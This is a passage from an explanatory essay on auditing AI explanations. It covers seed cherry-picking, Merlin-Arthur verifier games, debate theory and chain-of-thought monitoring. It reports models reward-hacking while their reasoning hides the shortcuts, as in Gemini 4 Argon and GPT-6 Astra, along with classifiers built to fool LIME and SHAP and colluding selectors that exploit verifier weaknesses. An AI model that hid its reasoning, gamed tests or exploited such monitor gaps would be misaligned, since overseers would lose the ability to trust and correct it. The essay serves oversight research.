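An auditor who receives one set of averages therefore can't tell whether the provider hid something or just used a different seed. But this result applies only to quality measures, which don't show which features an explanation changes. An auditor who suspects that a lender is hiding gender could run the unrestricted search on the same 500 people and count how often gender comes up. If it comes up regularly there but never in the lender's explanations, ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

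The lender could give a better excuse, though, by saying that it left gender out because applicants want to know what they can do to get a loan, and few would consider changing their gender. Leaving out features that people are unlikely to change makes sense when advising applicants, but it is a bad way to show an auditor how the model works.

Hinns and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only explanations can't detect cherry-picking if any model, method and ranking are allowed, because some combination could have produced whatever the auditor sees. Knowing the type of model can help. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear rule, but explains to women that they need an income above €50,000 and to men that they need one below it. In a linear rule, more income either always helps or always hurts, so the claim must be false. Applicants who pooled their explanations could discover this,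 though they still wouldn't know which explanations the lender had held back.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

Since checking afterwards works so poorly, Hinns and colleagues propose taking away the provider's choices beforehand. They say providers should disclose all parameters, seeds and computing budgets, and should state the budgets as numbers of evaluations because time limits depend on the hardware. If the method is random, a policy should determine the seeds, or the provider should report results over several seeds declared beforehand. Each industry should also agree on standard models, methods and rankings for its explanations.

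Letting a lender choose the seed makes cherry-picking much easier. Suppose a model relies so heavily on gender that four out of five runs produce an explanation that mentions it. A lender who can try ten seeds and report one has an 89% chance of finding an explanation that doesn't mention gender, and with 50 seeds the chance is almost 100%. If someone else names the seed in advance, the chance is only 20%. If the lender has to report all ten runs, about eight will mention gender.

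Naming the seed in advance works like opening loan checks at random, but only if the provider can't test seeds beforehand. A lender could try 50 seeds in private and then declare the one it liked best. Hinns and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a declared run shows only that the procedure could have produced the explanation, not that the explanation is typical of all the provider's runs. It would be safer for the lender to hand over its final model before the auditor draws the seeds.

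A fixed procedure also doesn't protect against a model built to deceive it, and could even help the model's builder. Slack and colleagues trained their detector on the kinds of altered copies that LIME and SHAP produce, which is easier if the regulator has announced which method it will use. An auditor could announce the ranking and the number of runs but keep some test cases secret and draw those from real records.

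The proposal seems worth adopting for models that make many similar decisions, such as credit scoring, where one standard can cover millions of cases. It prevents a provider from choosing the most flattering of many explanations. But the standard explanation may still not give the judge enough information, since an industry could agree on a procedure whose explanations never include gender.

### Written reasoning as a self-selected explanation

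Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer, and overseers read it to learn why the model did what it did. The model writes this account itself, including some considerations and leaving out others. The account can still be very useful. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, during coding tasks to look for *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the test that measures success without doing the task properly. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

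Reasoning can leave out what mattered even when nobody has given the model a motive to hide it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Sometimes a model answered yes to both or no to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Preliminary evidence suggests that the models were biased towards yes or no and rationalised that bias in their arguments. The rate was as high as 13% for some production models but 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raises the same concern.

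Training can make the omissions much more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% is the drop in how often hacking-related words appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. An overseer who only counted the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the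 end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run that Google looked at, the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The main run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Its researchers could tell what was happening because they could compare the reasoning with the solutions, which the model could not leave out.

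Leaving a model's reasoning unpenalised may not be enough to keep it revealing. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments that penalised a model for using a certain word in its final answer and checked whether the word also became rarer in its reasoning. In one task, the model had to work out which objects would set off a detector without using the word "detector" in its answer. If the penalty also affects the reasoning, a company that trains a model to give polite or harmless answers could make its reasoning less revealing without ever grading it.

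A common training setting had a similar effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with openly available models. The setting was a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from how it wrote before training. Models trained with the penalty still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Models trained without it showed more misaligned behaviour in other tests, so removing the penalty also has a drawback.

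How selective a model can be also depends on how well it controls what it writes while reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented poor control as reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily hide things there. That reassurance has not lasted. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control all along, but nobody knew because the test did not exist when the model came out.

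*astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also controls its reasoning much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and can do more without writing any reasoning. Monitoring the reasoning is therefore substantially less effective for Astra. OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on the reasoning and links the change to the model's greater capabilities. If that is right, Google's policy of leaving the reasoning alone removes one cause of selective accounts, but overseers will still increasingly have to check models' accounts against evidence the models didn't write.

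## Can a hostile selector guarantee that revealed features are informative?

Auditors struggle to spot a cherry-picked explanation afterwards, but they could train the judge against a selector that tries to deceive it and measure how often the deception works. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) work out when this test shows that the revealed features are informative. Merlin and Arthur are complexity theory's names for a powerful prover and the verifier it must convince.

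Here all the players are programs. Merlin sees the whole case and the right answer, and reveals a few features meant to lead the judge, Arthur, to that answer. Morgana also sees both, but reveals features meant to lead Arthur to the wrong answer. Both can reveal only features that are in the case. Arthur doesn't know which of them chose the features and may answer "don't know".

The *completeness error* is how often Arthur fails to give the right answer on Merlin's features, and the *soundness error* is how often Arthur gives the wrong answer on Morgana's. Abstaining counts toward the completeness error but not the soundness error.

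Suppose Arthur has to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and every photograph contains both sea and sky. Neither carries any information about the class, but Merlin and Arthur can still use them as a code.

1. Merlin reveals a patch of sea if the photograph shows a boat and a patch of sky if it shows an island. Arthur learns the code and is always right. This is encoding.
2. Morgana joins the training. Given a photograph of a boat, Morgana reveals the sky, and Arthur answers "island".
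3. Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
4. The code no longer works for Merlin either, because Arthur can't tell Merlin's patch of sky from Morgana's.
5. Merlin switches to features that Morgana can't find in the other class, such as the boat itself.

With the code in use, Arthur has no completeness error, but Morgana always fools him. Once Arthur abstains on sea and sky, Morgana always fails, but so does Merlin. The completeness and soundness errors are both low only when Merlin reveals the boat, so an overseer has to measure both.

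### From two error rates to a guarantee

A feature's *precision* is the share of all cases containing it that belong to the same class as the case it came from. This is delta with real cases as the completions. A patch of sky has a precision of 0.5 and a boat has a precision of 1. Since large features seldom recur in a collection, Wäldchen and colleagues look for a guarantee that doesn't require measuring precision directly. They prove that the average precision of Merlin's features is at least

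1 − *c* − (*κs*/*α*) ÷ (1 − *c* + *κs*/(*αB*)).

Here *c* is the completeness error and *s* the soundness error, each taken from the class where it is larger. *B* is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The *relative success rate*, *α*, is Morgana's success rate in the wrong class divided by Merlin's in the right class, counting only cases that contain a feature with which Merlin can persuade Arthur. *Asymmetric feature correlation*, *κ* (kappa), measures how differently the features cluster in the two classes.

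Suppose the completeness error is 0.05, the soundness error is 0.02, the classes are equally large and the selectors are equally able. At least 95% of boat photographs must contain a feature that Merlin uses to convince Arthur that a photograph shows a boat. At most 2% of island photographs can contain one, because Morgana could use it to fool Arthur and she succeeds on at most 2% of them. The odds that a photograph with such a feature shows an island are therefore at most 0.02 to 0.95, a probability of about 0.02. If this also holds for each feature separately, kappa is 1. Adding the 0.05 for cases where Merlin fails gives about 0.07, so the precision is at least about 0.93.

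When features cluster differently in the two classes, the odds for a single feature can be up to kappa times worse than for the whole set.

| Kappa | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information | Soundness error needed to guarantee 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.44 | None | 0.0004 |

The information column uses another result from the same paper. When the classes are equally large, a feature of average precision *p* carries at least 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits about the class, out of a possible 1. Uninformative features have a precision of 0.5, so a guaranteed precision of 0.44 does not ensure that the features are informative.

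A weak Morgana lowers the guaranteed precision just as a large kappa does. If Morgana succeeds a tenth as often as Merlin and kappa is 1, the guarantee is again 0.78. Unequal classes also make the guarantee less useful. If nine cases in ten belong to one class, an uninformative feature has an average precision of 0.82, which is higher than the 0.74 guaranteed for a kappa of 10.

The guarantee is also an average over cases. Even with an average precision of 0.93, up to 14% of Merlin's selections could be no better than a coin toss. The error rates are also measured on a limited number of tests. With 10,000 test cases from each class, the true rates could each be 1.5 percentage points higher than measured, at 95% confidence. That would lower the guarantee for a kappa of 10 from 0.78 to 0.66.

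### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues explain kappa with a collection of 14 pictures. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture that shows six different fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show a different one of those fruits, and one picture that shows all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so each has a precision of only 0.5.

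Merlin can still reveal a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur can answer accordingly. This fails only for the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones where Morgana can fool Arthur, so both errors are 1/7. All the fish appear together in one picture in one class but in separate pictures in the other, which makes kappa 6. The bound then guarantees a precision of at least 0.36, and the true precision is 0.5. With 100 kinds of fish and fruit instead of six, both errors would fall below 1%, but the features would be just as uninformative.

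Clustering can also help the judge. In the loan example, suppose Arthur approves on two passes and refuses on two failures. Merlin always succeeds, but Morgana can find a misleading pair in 10 of the 16 patterns in each class. Having some pair of passes is only 62% reliable as a sign that an applicant deserves approval, as it was with the broker. Yet any particular pair has a precision of 0.875, because applicants who deserve approval have at least three such pairs and the others have at most one.

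A guarantee without kappa is possible if Morgana plays perfectly. Suppose the best possible Arthur fails on a share *ε* of cases against the best possible Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that Merlin's features completely determine the class once at most that share of cases is removed. In the fish and fruit example, removing the two crowded pictures is enough. But an overseer judging a new case may not know whether it is one that had to be removed.

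Both guarantees also require Arthur to judge each selector's features separately. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which no single feature is informative, yet Arthur is always right when he sees both selectors' features together, as in a debate.

### Hiding discrimination, and checking the bound

To see whether the method resists manipulation, Wäldchen and colleagues tried to build a classifier that would accept only men without revealing that it used sex. They used the same census records as Hinns and colleagues, with equal numbers of men and women, and left out marital status and relationship because these are closely tied to sex. Merlin could reveal one feature and was penalized for revealing sex.

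| Arthur's training | Penalty for revealing sex | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Without Morgana | None | Merlin reveals sex |
| Without Morgana | 3.5 | Merlin hides sex, revealing education for men and working hours for women |
| With Morgana | 3.5 | Merlin reveals sex despite the penalty |
| With Morgana | 10 | Merlin hides sex, and Arthur is right only 45% of the time |

Without Morgana in training, education and working hours worked as a code, but Morgana could exploit it by swapping the two features. With Morgana in training, the classifier had to show what it was using or lose accuracy. Wäldchen and colleagues treat 45% accuracy as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination had stopped. The figure doesn't quite establish that, because Arthur can abstain, and a judge who is right 45% of the time and abstains otherwise isn't guessing.

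Standard explanation methods did much worse. For each of six attribution methods, Wäldchen and colleagues trained an ordinary network to discriminate by sex while keeping the method's score for sex low. Every network was more than 98% accurate, yet none of the methods highlighted sex strongly.

Wäldchen and colleagues also compared the bound with measured precision on handwritten digits, using two digits at a time. Small groups of pixels recur in many of these images, so one can count how often each group appears with each digit. One group that Merlin picked from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s. They assumed that neither kappa nor a weak Morgana would matter much, and the bound never exceeded the measured precision.

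The two were close when Merlin could reveal many pixels, but the bound fell sharply when he could reveal only a few. This was partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the digits, and the bound depends on the worse one. The bound was also too pessimistic when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana could search each test image directly. These results support the assumption for two-digit problems, but the paper calls for more extensive tests on other data.

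### What an auditor cannot measure

Wäldchen and colleagues imagine regulators requiring companies to use such classifiers, for example in hiring. An auditor would treat the classifier's past decisions as correct, which makes completeness perfect by definition. The auditor would then test soundness with a separate Morgana. If Arthur passed, Merlin's features would have to be the real basis of the decisions, and the auditor could check them for race or sex.

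But the auditor wouldn't know kappa. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that kappa can't exceed the number of possible features in a single case. If the features are square patches of a fixed size, there are roughly as many as there are pixels in the image. For the 784-pixel images of digits, the guaranteed precision would be below 0.01 if kappa were at that limit and the error rates were those above. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, the limit grows exponentially with the size of the image.

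The auditor also can't be sure that the new Morgana searches as well as the company's Merlin. This may not matter for a table with 14 fields, because Morgana can try all 3,432 ways to reveal seven of them. In larger cases, Morgana may search less well than Merlin even with equal computing power.

In an example from the paper, every image in one class has exactly *k* non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed total. For each of these images, the other class contains one with the same *k* pixels among many other non-zero ones. Merlin reveals the *k* pixels for the first class, which are easy to find because the rest are zero, and any *k* + 1 non-zero pixels for the second. Arthur checks the number of pixels and their total, and always classifies the image correctly. Yet the *k* pixels carry no information about the class, because they appear in one image from each. To exploit this, Morgana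 would have to find *k* pixels in an image from the second class that add up to the total, which is NP-hard.

Wäldchen and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in real data. That seems plausible for photographs, but an AI system trying to deceive its overseer might look for this kind of asymmetry.

### How hard deceptive schemes are to find

A high kappa does harm only if Merlin and Arthur find a way to use it. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) studies how they could collude to use the least informative features possible while keeping both error rates acceptable, and proves that this problem is NP-hard.

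The proof starts from a network of people, some of whom know each other. For each pair of acquaintances, the dataset has two cases inside the class. Both contain an honest feature, which occurs nowhere else, and a deceptive feature, which also occurs in two cases outside the class, one for each of the two people. The deceptive feature therefore has a precision of 0.5. Each outside case that contains a deceptive feature in use gives Morgana a chance to fool Arthur, so the colluders can allow only a limited number of such cases, say *k*. To use as many deceptive features as possible, they have to find the group of *k* people that contains the most pairs of acquaintances, which is a known NP-hard problem.

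The Dense-vs-Random conjecture is an unproved claim about how hard it is to detect dense clusters in random networks. If it holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a scheme within a factor much smaller than *m*^(1/8) of the most deceptive one, where *m* is the number of possible features. For a million features, that factor is only about 5.6, ignoring constants. The precision an auditor would infer from the error rates can exceed the worst possible precision by a far larger factor, on the order of *m*.

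Wäldchen therefore warns that the result doesn't rule out deception. Like the earlier hardness results, it concerns only the worst case. Colluders would also need a scheme learned from training cases to work on new ones. Together, these points suggest that a high kappa will seldom cause trouble by accident, but they don't give an auditor a value of kappa to put into the bound.

### From pixels to concepts

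Sets of pixels are hard for people to interpret, and the method works poorly on large photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) has Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to score each photograph against 10,000 common words and phrases. Each selector picks 32 of these scores, and Arthur sees only those. For computer-generated scenes, another program describes the objects, and each selector picks 12 of 64 features.

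| Images | Right on Merlin's pixels | Right on Merlin's concepts | Ordinary network on the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 15.3% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 35.1% | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic (photographs sorted by logical rules) | 42.6% | 75.4% | 65.8% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (generated scenes, 7 classes) | 97.6% | 97.9% | 98.7% |

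With concepts, Arthur avoided a wrong answer on Morgana's selections at least 97.8% of the time on every dataset. With pixels, it did so 96.3% of the time on CIFAR-100 but was right on only 15.3% of Merlin's selections, so it must have abstained often. When Turan and colleagues trained Arthur without Morgana, accuracy on Merlin's concepts hardly changed, but Arthur avoided a wrong answer on Morgana's concepts only 38% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 10% on ImageNet, a drop that an overseer who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

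The comparison between pixels and concepts isn't quite fair. CLIP computes every score from the whole photograph, so 32 scores can contain far more information than 32 pixels. A judge also can't check the scores directly, as it could with raw pixels. If CLIP's scores are wrong, neither selector can correct them, so the overseer has to trust CLIP as well.

Turan and colleagues don't calculate a guaranteed precision for their results. They can't estimate kappa or Morgana's relative success rate, and CLIP's scores are so finely graded that two photographs almost never share exactly the same values. Even if they could calculate the bound, it would be useless on ImageNet. It can't exceed the completeness, which averages 67%, while an uninformative feature already has an average precision of about 0.998 when the task is to tell one class from the other 999. They therefore treat the theory as a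 motivation for the method and rely on the measured error rates.

### Answers from documents

In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) use a similar method to train language models to answer questions from documents. Arthur is the language model, and the selectors hide parts of the document. Parcalabescu, in an article also called *Bounding Hallucinations*, gives the example of a buyer who found a defect 15 working days ago and has now notified the supplier by signed letter. One clause of the contract requires notice in writing, and another requires it within ten working days. Merlin keeps the ten-day clause. Morgana hides it and leaves the writing clause, so a careless model will answer that the notice was in time. A well-trained model should answer that the document doesn't settle the question.

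The program chooses what to hide by hiding one piece of the text at a time and measuring how the model's answer changes. On passages chosen by Morgana, training reduced wrong answers by 25 to 60 percentage points compared with a model given only instructions. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced them by 2 to 50 points at about the same accuracy.

Deiseroth and colleagues also calculate how much information about the right answer must have come from the document. With completeness and soundness of 90% each, they get at least 0.28 bits out of 1. But their formula leaves out kappa and the relative success rate, which is the same as setting both to 1. With the same error rates, the guarantee would fall to 0.14 bits if kappa were 2, and to about 0.02 if it were 4.

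Parcalabescu argues that choosing sentences by an approximate method only makes the bound more cautious, but this is true only of Merlin, whose poor choices raise the completeness error. If Morgana overlooks a misleading selection, Arthur looks sounder than it is. Hiding one sentence at a time could also miss important sentences that repeat each other. If two sentences both state the deadline, hiding either one changes little, so neither looks important. Parcalabescu reports that the method's choices agree closely with those of an exhaustive search, which is a better reason to trust the figures.

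### Informative and causal features

An informative feature may have nothing to do with why a case belongs to its class. When Wäldchen and colleagues put relationship and marital status back into the census data, Merlin could avoid revealing sex and Arthur was still right 71% of the time, mostly by relying on the relationship feature. Morgana couldn't prevent this, because that feature carries information about sex. The auditor can see that the classifier uses relationship, but people have to decide whether this is discrimination.

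The same applies to accidental patterns in the data. If every boat in a dataset is at sea and every island photograph shows only land, the sea is a perfectly precise feature, and Morgana can't find it in any island photograph. The rulers in the cancer photographs would pass the test for the same reason if they appeared only next to cancers. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a version of their bound for this situation. If its conditions hold, a feature that Merlin selects is probably either informative in the world at large or misrepresented in the dataset. So if Merlin keeps revealing an odd feature, the auditor has a good idea where the data may be biased.

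Parcalabescu suggests that the game can also teach a classifier to look at the animal even if every cow in its training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. In this version, Arthur must abstain on whatever Morgana leaves visible. But that rule doesn't favour the animal over the background. If Arthur starts out relying on grass, Merlin will keep the grass and Morgana will hide it, so training could just as well strengthen that reliance.

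Turan and colleagues state that their method gives no causal guarantee. Their tests show why, since Morgana can expose a misleading feature only if the data contain cases in which it misleads. They trained classifiers on generated scenes with three classes, in which an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a cube, was linked to the class, and tested them on scenes without that link. When every training scene had the link, the version with Merlin and Morgana was right 94.2% of the time, slightly less than the 95.0% for a similar network without them. After they added 525 scenes without the link, about 5% of the data, accuracy was 98.9% with the selectors and 96.1% without them.

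## When does a debate that reveals raw features reach the fully informed answer?

Debaters answer each other in front of the judge, whereas Merlin and Morgana never answer each other in front of Arthur. In the loan example, suppose a broker who wants approval and a rival who wants refusal each reveal two of the five checks, with the broker showing passes and the rival showing failures. In 20 of the 32 patterns, the results split three to two, so each party has two favourable results to show. A judge who only counts the revealed results sees a tie. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, it gets 10 of the 32 patterns wrong on average. In the other 12 patterns, one party has at most one favourable result and rightly loses.

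The debate shows the judge four checks, but the judge would be right just as often after seeing two picked by the broker alone, and would always be right if the broker could show three.

### Which check answers which

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) analyses a debate over five such yes-or-no features with an even tighter limit of two arguments in total. Each argument reveals the value of one feature that favours the speaker, and nobody can lie. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rules that lead the judge to the wrong verdict in the fewest patterns of feature values.

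Suppose first that only the broker speaks. If the judge approves any applicant shown to have two passes, the judge makes ten mistakes, one for each pattern with exactly two passes. The judge does better by putting checks 1 to 3 in one group and checks 4 and 5 in another, and requiring two passes from the same group. Anyone with three passes has two in one of the groups, so every deserving applicant is still approved. An undeserving applicant is approved only if both passes fall in the same group, which happens in four patterns.

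The best rule of all gives the broker one argument and lets the rival answer it.

| The broker shows a pass on | The rival wins by showing a failure on |
|---|---|
| Check 1 | Check 2 |
| Check 2 | Check 3 or 5 |
| Check 3 | Check 4 |
| Check 4 | Check 2 or 5 |
| Check 5 | Check 1 or 4 |

For example, if an applicant passes checks 2, 3 and 5, the broker shows check 2. The rival needs a failure on check 3 or 5 and has none, so the judge approves. The judge has seen only one pass but can infer the other two because the rival had no failure to show. Under this rule, the judge makes three mistakes, approving applicants who pass only checks 1 and 2 or only checks 3 and 4, and refusing those who pass only checks 1, 3 and 5.

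No rule of this kind can do better. An opening wins only if the opening check and every check that could answer it pass, so a rule amounts to at most five winning sets of passes.

- A winning set with a single check causes five mistakes by itself.
- A winning pair causes one mistake, when the applicant passes those two checks and no others. Three pairs therefore cause at least three mistakes.
- Two pairs cover at most six of the ten patterns with exactly three passes. The other three sets cover at most three more, so at least one deserving applicant loses, which again makes three mistakes.
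- With one pair there are at least four mistakes, and with none at least five.

If the two parties must speak simultaneously, the minimum is five mistakes. One rule that achieves this minimum arranges the checks in a circle, and the rival wins by showing a failure next to the pass the broker shows. When only checks 1 and 2 are passes, the rival must show check 5 to beat check 1 or check 3 to beat check 2, without knowing which one the broker will show. In ten patterns the outcome depends on a guess like this, and half of the guesses are wrong.

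| Format, with two arguments in total | Fewest mistakes in 32 patterns |
|---|---|
| One speaker | 4 |
| Two speakers at once | 5 |
| Two speakers in turn | 3 |

All five checks are independent and carry equal weight, yet under the best rule, whether a failure rebuts a pass depends on which checks are involved. A failure on check 3 doesn't rebut a pass on check 1, because a rival who could have shown a failure on check 2 would have done so. The judge can therefore infer a pass on check 2, and three of the four remaining patterns deserve approval. If the rival shows a failure on check 2 instead, only one in five does. In a later note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein show that a judge who reasons this way has no incentive to abandon the rule.

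But the same debate has another equilibrium, in which each party shows the next favourable check in numerical order, and this equilibrium produces seven mistakes. The judge therefore does better by announcing the rule beforehand than by waiting for one to emerge.

People seem to have some intuition for such rules. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer an expert's report that one television channel was better on Tuesday, when the reports for Wednesday and Thursday both favoured the other channel. About 69% chose Wednesday, perhaps because skipping it would look like admitting that Wednesday's report was unfavourable. These were small, informal surveys, and the best rule is much harder to express than "answer with something close". If the rule can refer only to the two groups of checks, the best debate leads to seven mistakes, while requiring a single speaker to show two passes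 from one group still leads to only four. An overseer who needs a simple rule may therefore do better with one explainer and a well-chosen standard of proof than with a debate.

### Feature debate

The judge in these examples draws conclusions from what the debaters leave out. Kovařík and Carey study a judge who doesn't. In their *feature debate*, the two debaters simultaneously commit to answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, each between 0 and 1. A random draw decides who starts, and they take turns until each has revealed *N* features. They never lie, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge can check one feature. The judge's final estimate is

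*f̂* = E[*f(w)* | revealed features],

the average answer over all the worlds that fit those features, weighted by how likely each world was beforehand. The first debater scores |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|, and the second scores the negative of that.

The debater with the higher answer therefore tries to raise the estimate, and the opponent tries to lower it. If both play perfectly, the final estimate when the debater raising it speaks last (the high estimate) is at least as high as when the debater lowering it speaks last (the low estimate). Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those from the low estimate to the high one, inclusive. The largest error among these answers is the distance from the truth to the farther estimate.

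*N* rounds are enough if the answer depends on at most *N* features. Either debater can use its turns to reveal all of them, and the judge's estimate then equals *f(w)* whatever else the opponent reveals. The upward debater can therefore keep the estimate from ending below the truth, and the downward debater can keep it from ending above. This means the high and low estimates both equal the truth, so the truth is the only best answer.

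The same proof works if the particular case has a sufficient subset of at most *N* features, since revealing that subset also determines the estimate. Three rounds are therefore enough for the loan, even though the verdict depends on five checks.

### One round too few

If the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the debate can fail completely. Suppose the answer is yes only if *N* + 1 requirements are all met, and they are. The honest debater can show only *N* of them, and the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant features. If each requirement is met half the time, the judge ends up giving yes a probability of 1/2. If each is met one time in a hundred, the judge gives it 0.01, although the correct probability is 1.

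Kovařík and Carey get the maximum error of 1 by letting each feature take any value from 0 to 1 and counting a requirement as met only if the value is exactly 1. A judge who has seen that all but one of the requirements are met still gives yes a probability of 0. Cases with this error are extremely rare, so they add almost nothing to the average error.

Parity also makes the average error large. If each feature is a fair coin toss and one of the *N* + 1 remains hidden, the judge's estimate is always 1/2, and both debaters answer 1/2. The truth is always 0 or 1, so the error is always 1/2.

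In that case, the judge is at least properly uncertain. When features are rarely present, parity can make the judge confident and wrong. In the earlier example of the monitoring switch, suppose the log has ten lines and presses usually occur on only 1% of lines, but all ten lines in this log are presses. After the first revealed press, the judge gives a probability of 0.92 that the total is odd, because more presses seem unlikely. The second press lowers this to 0.07, and the third raises it to 0.93. The judge therefore sides with whichever debater speaks last, unless a debater can reveal every line.

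A debater can also waste the opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey's *stalling* example adds an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to a question. In a coding agent's log, the problem might be a line showing the agent deleting a database, and the fix a later line showing it restoring a backup. Neither affects the judge's estimate at first. Once the dishonest debater reveals the deletion, the estimate drops almost to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the restoration.

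If the honest case takes *K* features to prove and there are *d* such problems, each with a fix that takes *k* features to show, the honest debater may need *K* + *dk* turns. Eight turns are plenty for a five-feature proof, but with three problems that each have a two-feature fix, the honest debater may need 11. The dishonest debater uses only three turns to raise these problems and reveals nothing false.

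### When reasons add up

A debate is easier to analyse when it weighs independent pros and cons. Suppose the question is how likely some fact *X* is, given all the features, and the features are independent of one another once we know whether *X* is true. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds on *X* by one ratio for each revealed feature: the probability of that feature if *X* is true, divided by its probability if *X* is false. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

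final log-odds = prior log-odds + *s*₁ + *s*₂ + …,

where the strength *s* of a feature is the natural logarithm of its ratio. A strength of 1.0 means that the feature is about 2.7 times as likely if *X* is true, and a strength of −1.0 means the reverse.

Each debater reveals its strongest reasons, and the order does not affect the sum. The high and low estimates are therefore equal, so there is only one best answer. In log-odds, this answer differs from the full-information answer by the total strength of one side's unrevealed reasons minus that of the other's.

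Suppose the prior is even. The first side has one reason of strength 1.0 and ten of strength 0.2, for a total of 3.0. The second side has reasons of strength 1.0 and 0.9, for a total of 1.9. Full information therefore gives log-odds of +1.1 for the first side, a probability of 0.75. A debater who runs out of reasons can reveal irrelevant features.

| Features revealed by each side | Log-odds for the true side | Probability |
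|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.2 − 1.9 = −0.7 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.4 − 1.9 = −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.8 − 1.9 = −0.1 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 2.0 − 1.9 = +0.1 | 0.52 |
| 11 | 3.0 − 1.9 = +1.1 | 0.75 |

The second round makes the verdict worse, and the true side doesn't lead until the sixth. A short debate favours the side whose evidence is concentrated in a few strong reasons, even if the other side has more evidence in total. Irrelevant features delay the true side's lead further, because the false side can reveal them instead of its opponent's reasons. If the rules banned them, the false side would have to start revealing its opponent's reasons in the third round, and the true side would lead after four rounds.

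Kovařík and Carey point out that if debaters reveal their strongest reasons first, the judge can sometimes stop early. After two rounds of a five-round debate, the true side is 0.7 behind and has just used a reason worth 0.2, so its last three reasons can add at most 0.6, which isn't enough to catch up. The judge can stop there without changing who wins, but the verdict is still wrong.

A judge who knows how many relevant features there are can also work out how far the hidden ones could shift the log-odds. Here there are 13 features, and nine are still hidden after two rounds. Each could favour the true side by up to 0.2, so the full-information log-odds could be as high as −0.7 + 1.8 = +1.1, which is their actual value in this case. The judge therefore can't rule out that the currently losing side is right.

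### When each feature matters less than the last

Debates can also come close to the truth early if most features have little influence on the answer. In another of Kovařík and Carey's models, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, which halves the range of values that feature could have. They assume that the answer is smooth, meaning that changing the first feature from 0 to 1 moves the answer by at most *L*/2, changing the second moves it by at most *L*/4, and changing the *i*th moves it by at most *L*/2^*i*, where *L* is a constant.

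A debater who wants an accurate estimate can reveal a digit of feature 1, then one each of features 1 and 2, then one each of features 1, 2 and 3. After *n* such passes, which take *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns, each of the first *n* features can still move the answer by at most *L*/2^(*n* + 1). All the later features together can move it by at most *L*/2^*n*. The remaining error is therefore at most

*L*(*n* + 2)/2^(*n* + 1).

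This bound is 0.31*L* after six turns, 0.11*L* after 15 and 0.02*L* after 36. Either debater can enforce it, whatever the other does. Kovařík and Carey state it more simply as *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Their version is a little too optimistic for short debates, since it gives 0.25*L* after six turns.

The bound might be useful for a credit score in which a few items make up most of the total. It is useless for a log in which any one of thousands of lines could prove misconduct, because any line can matter as much as any other.

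### Swapping the order

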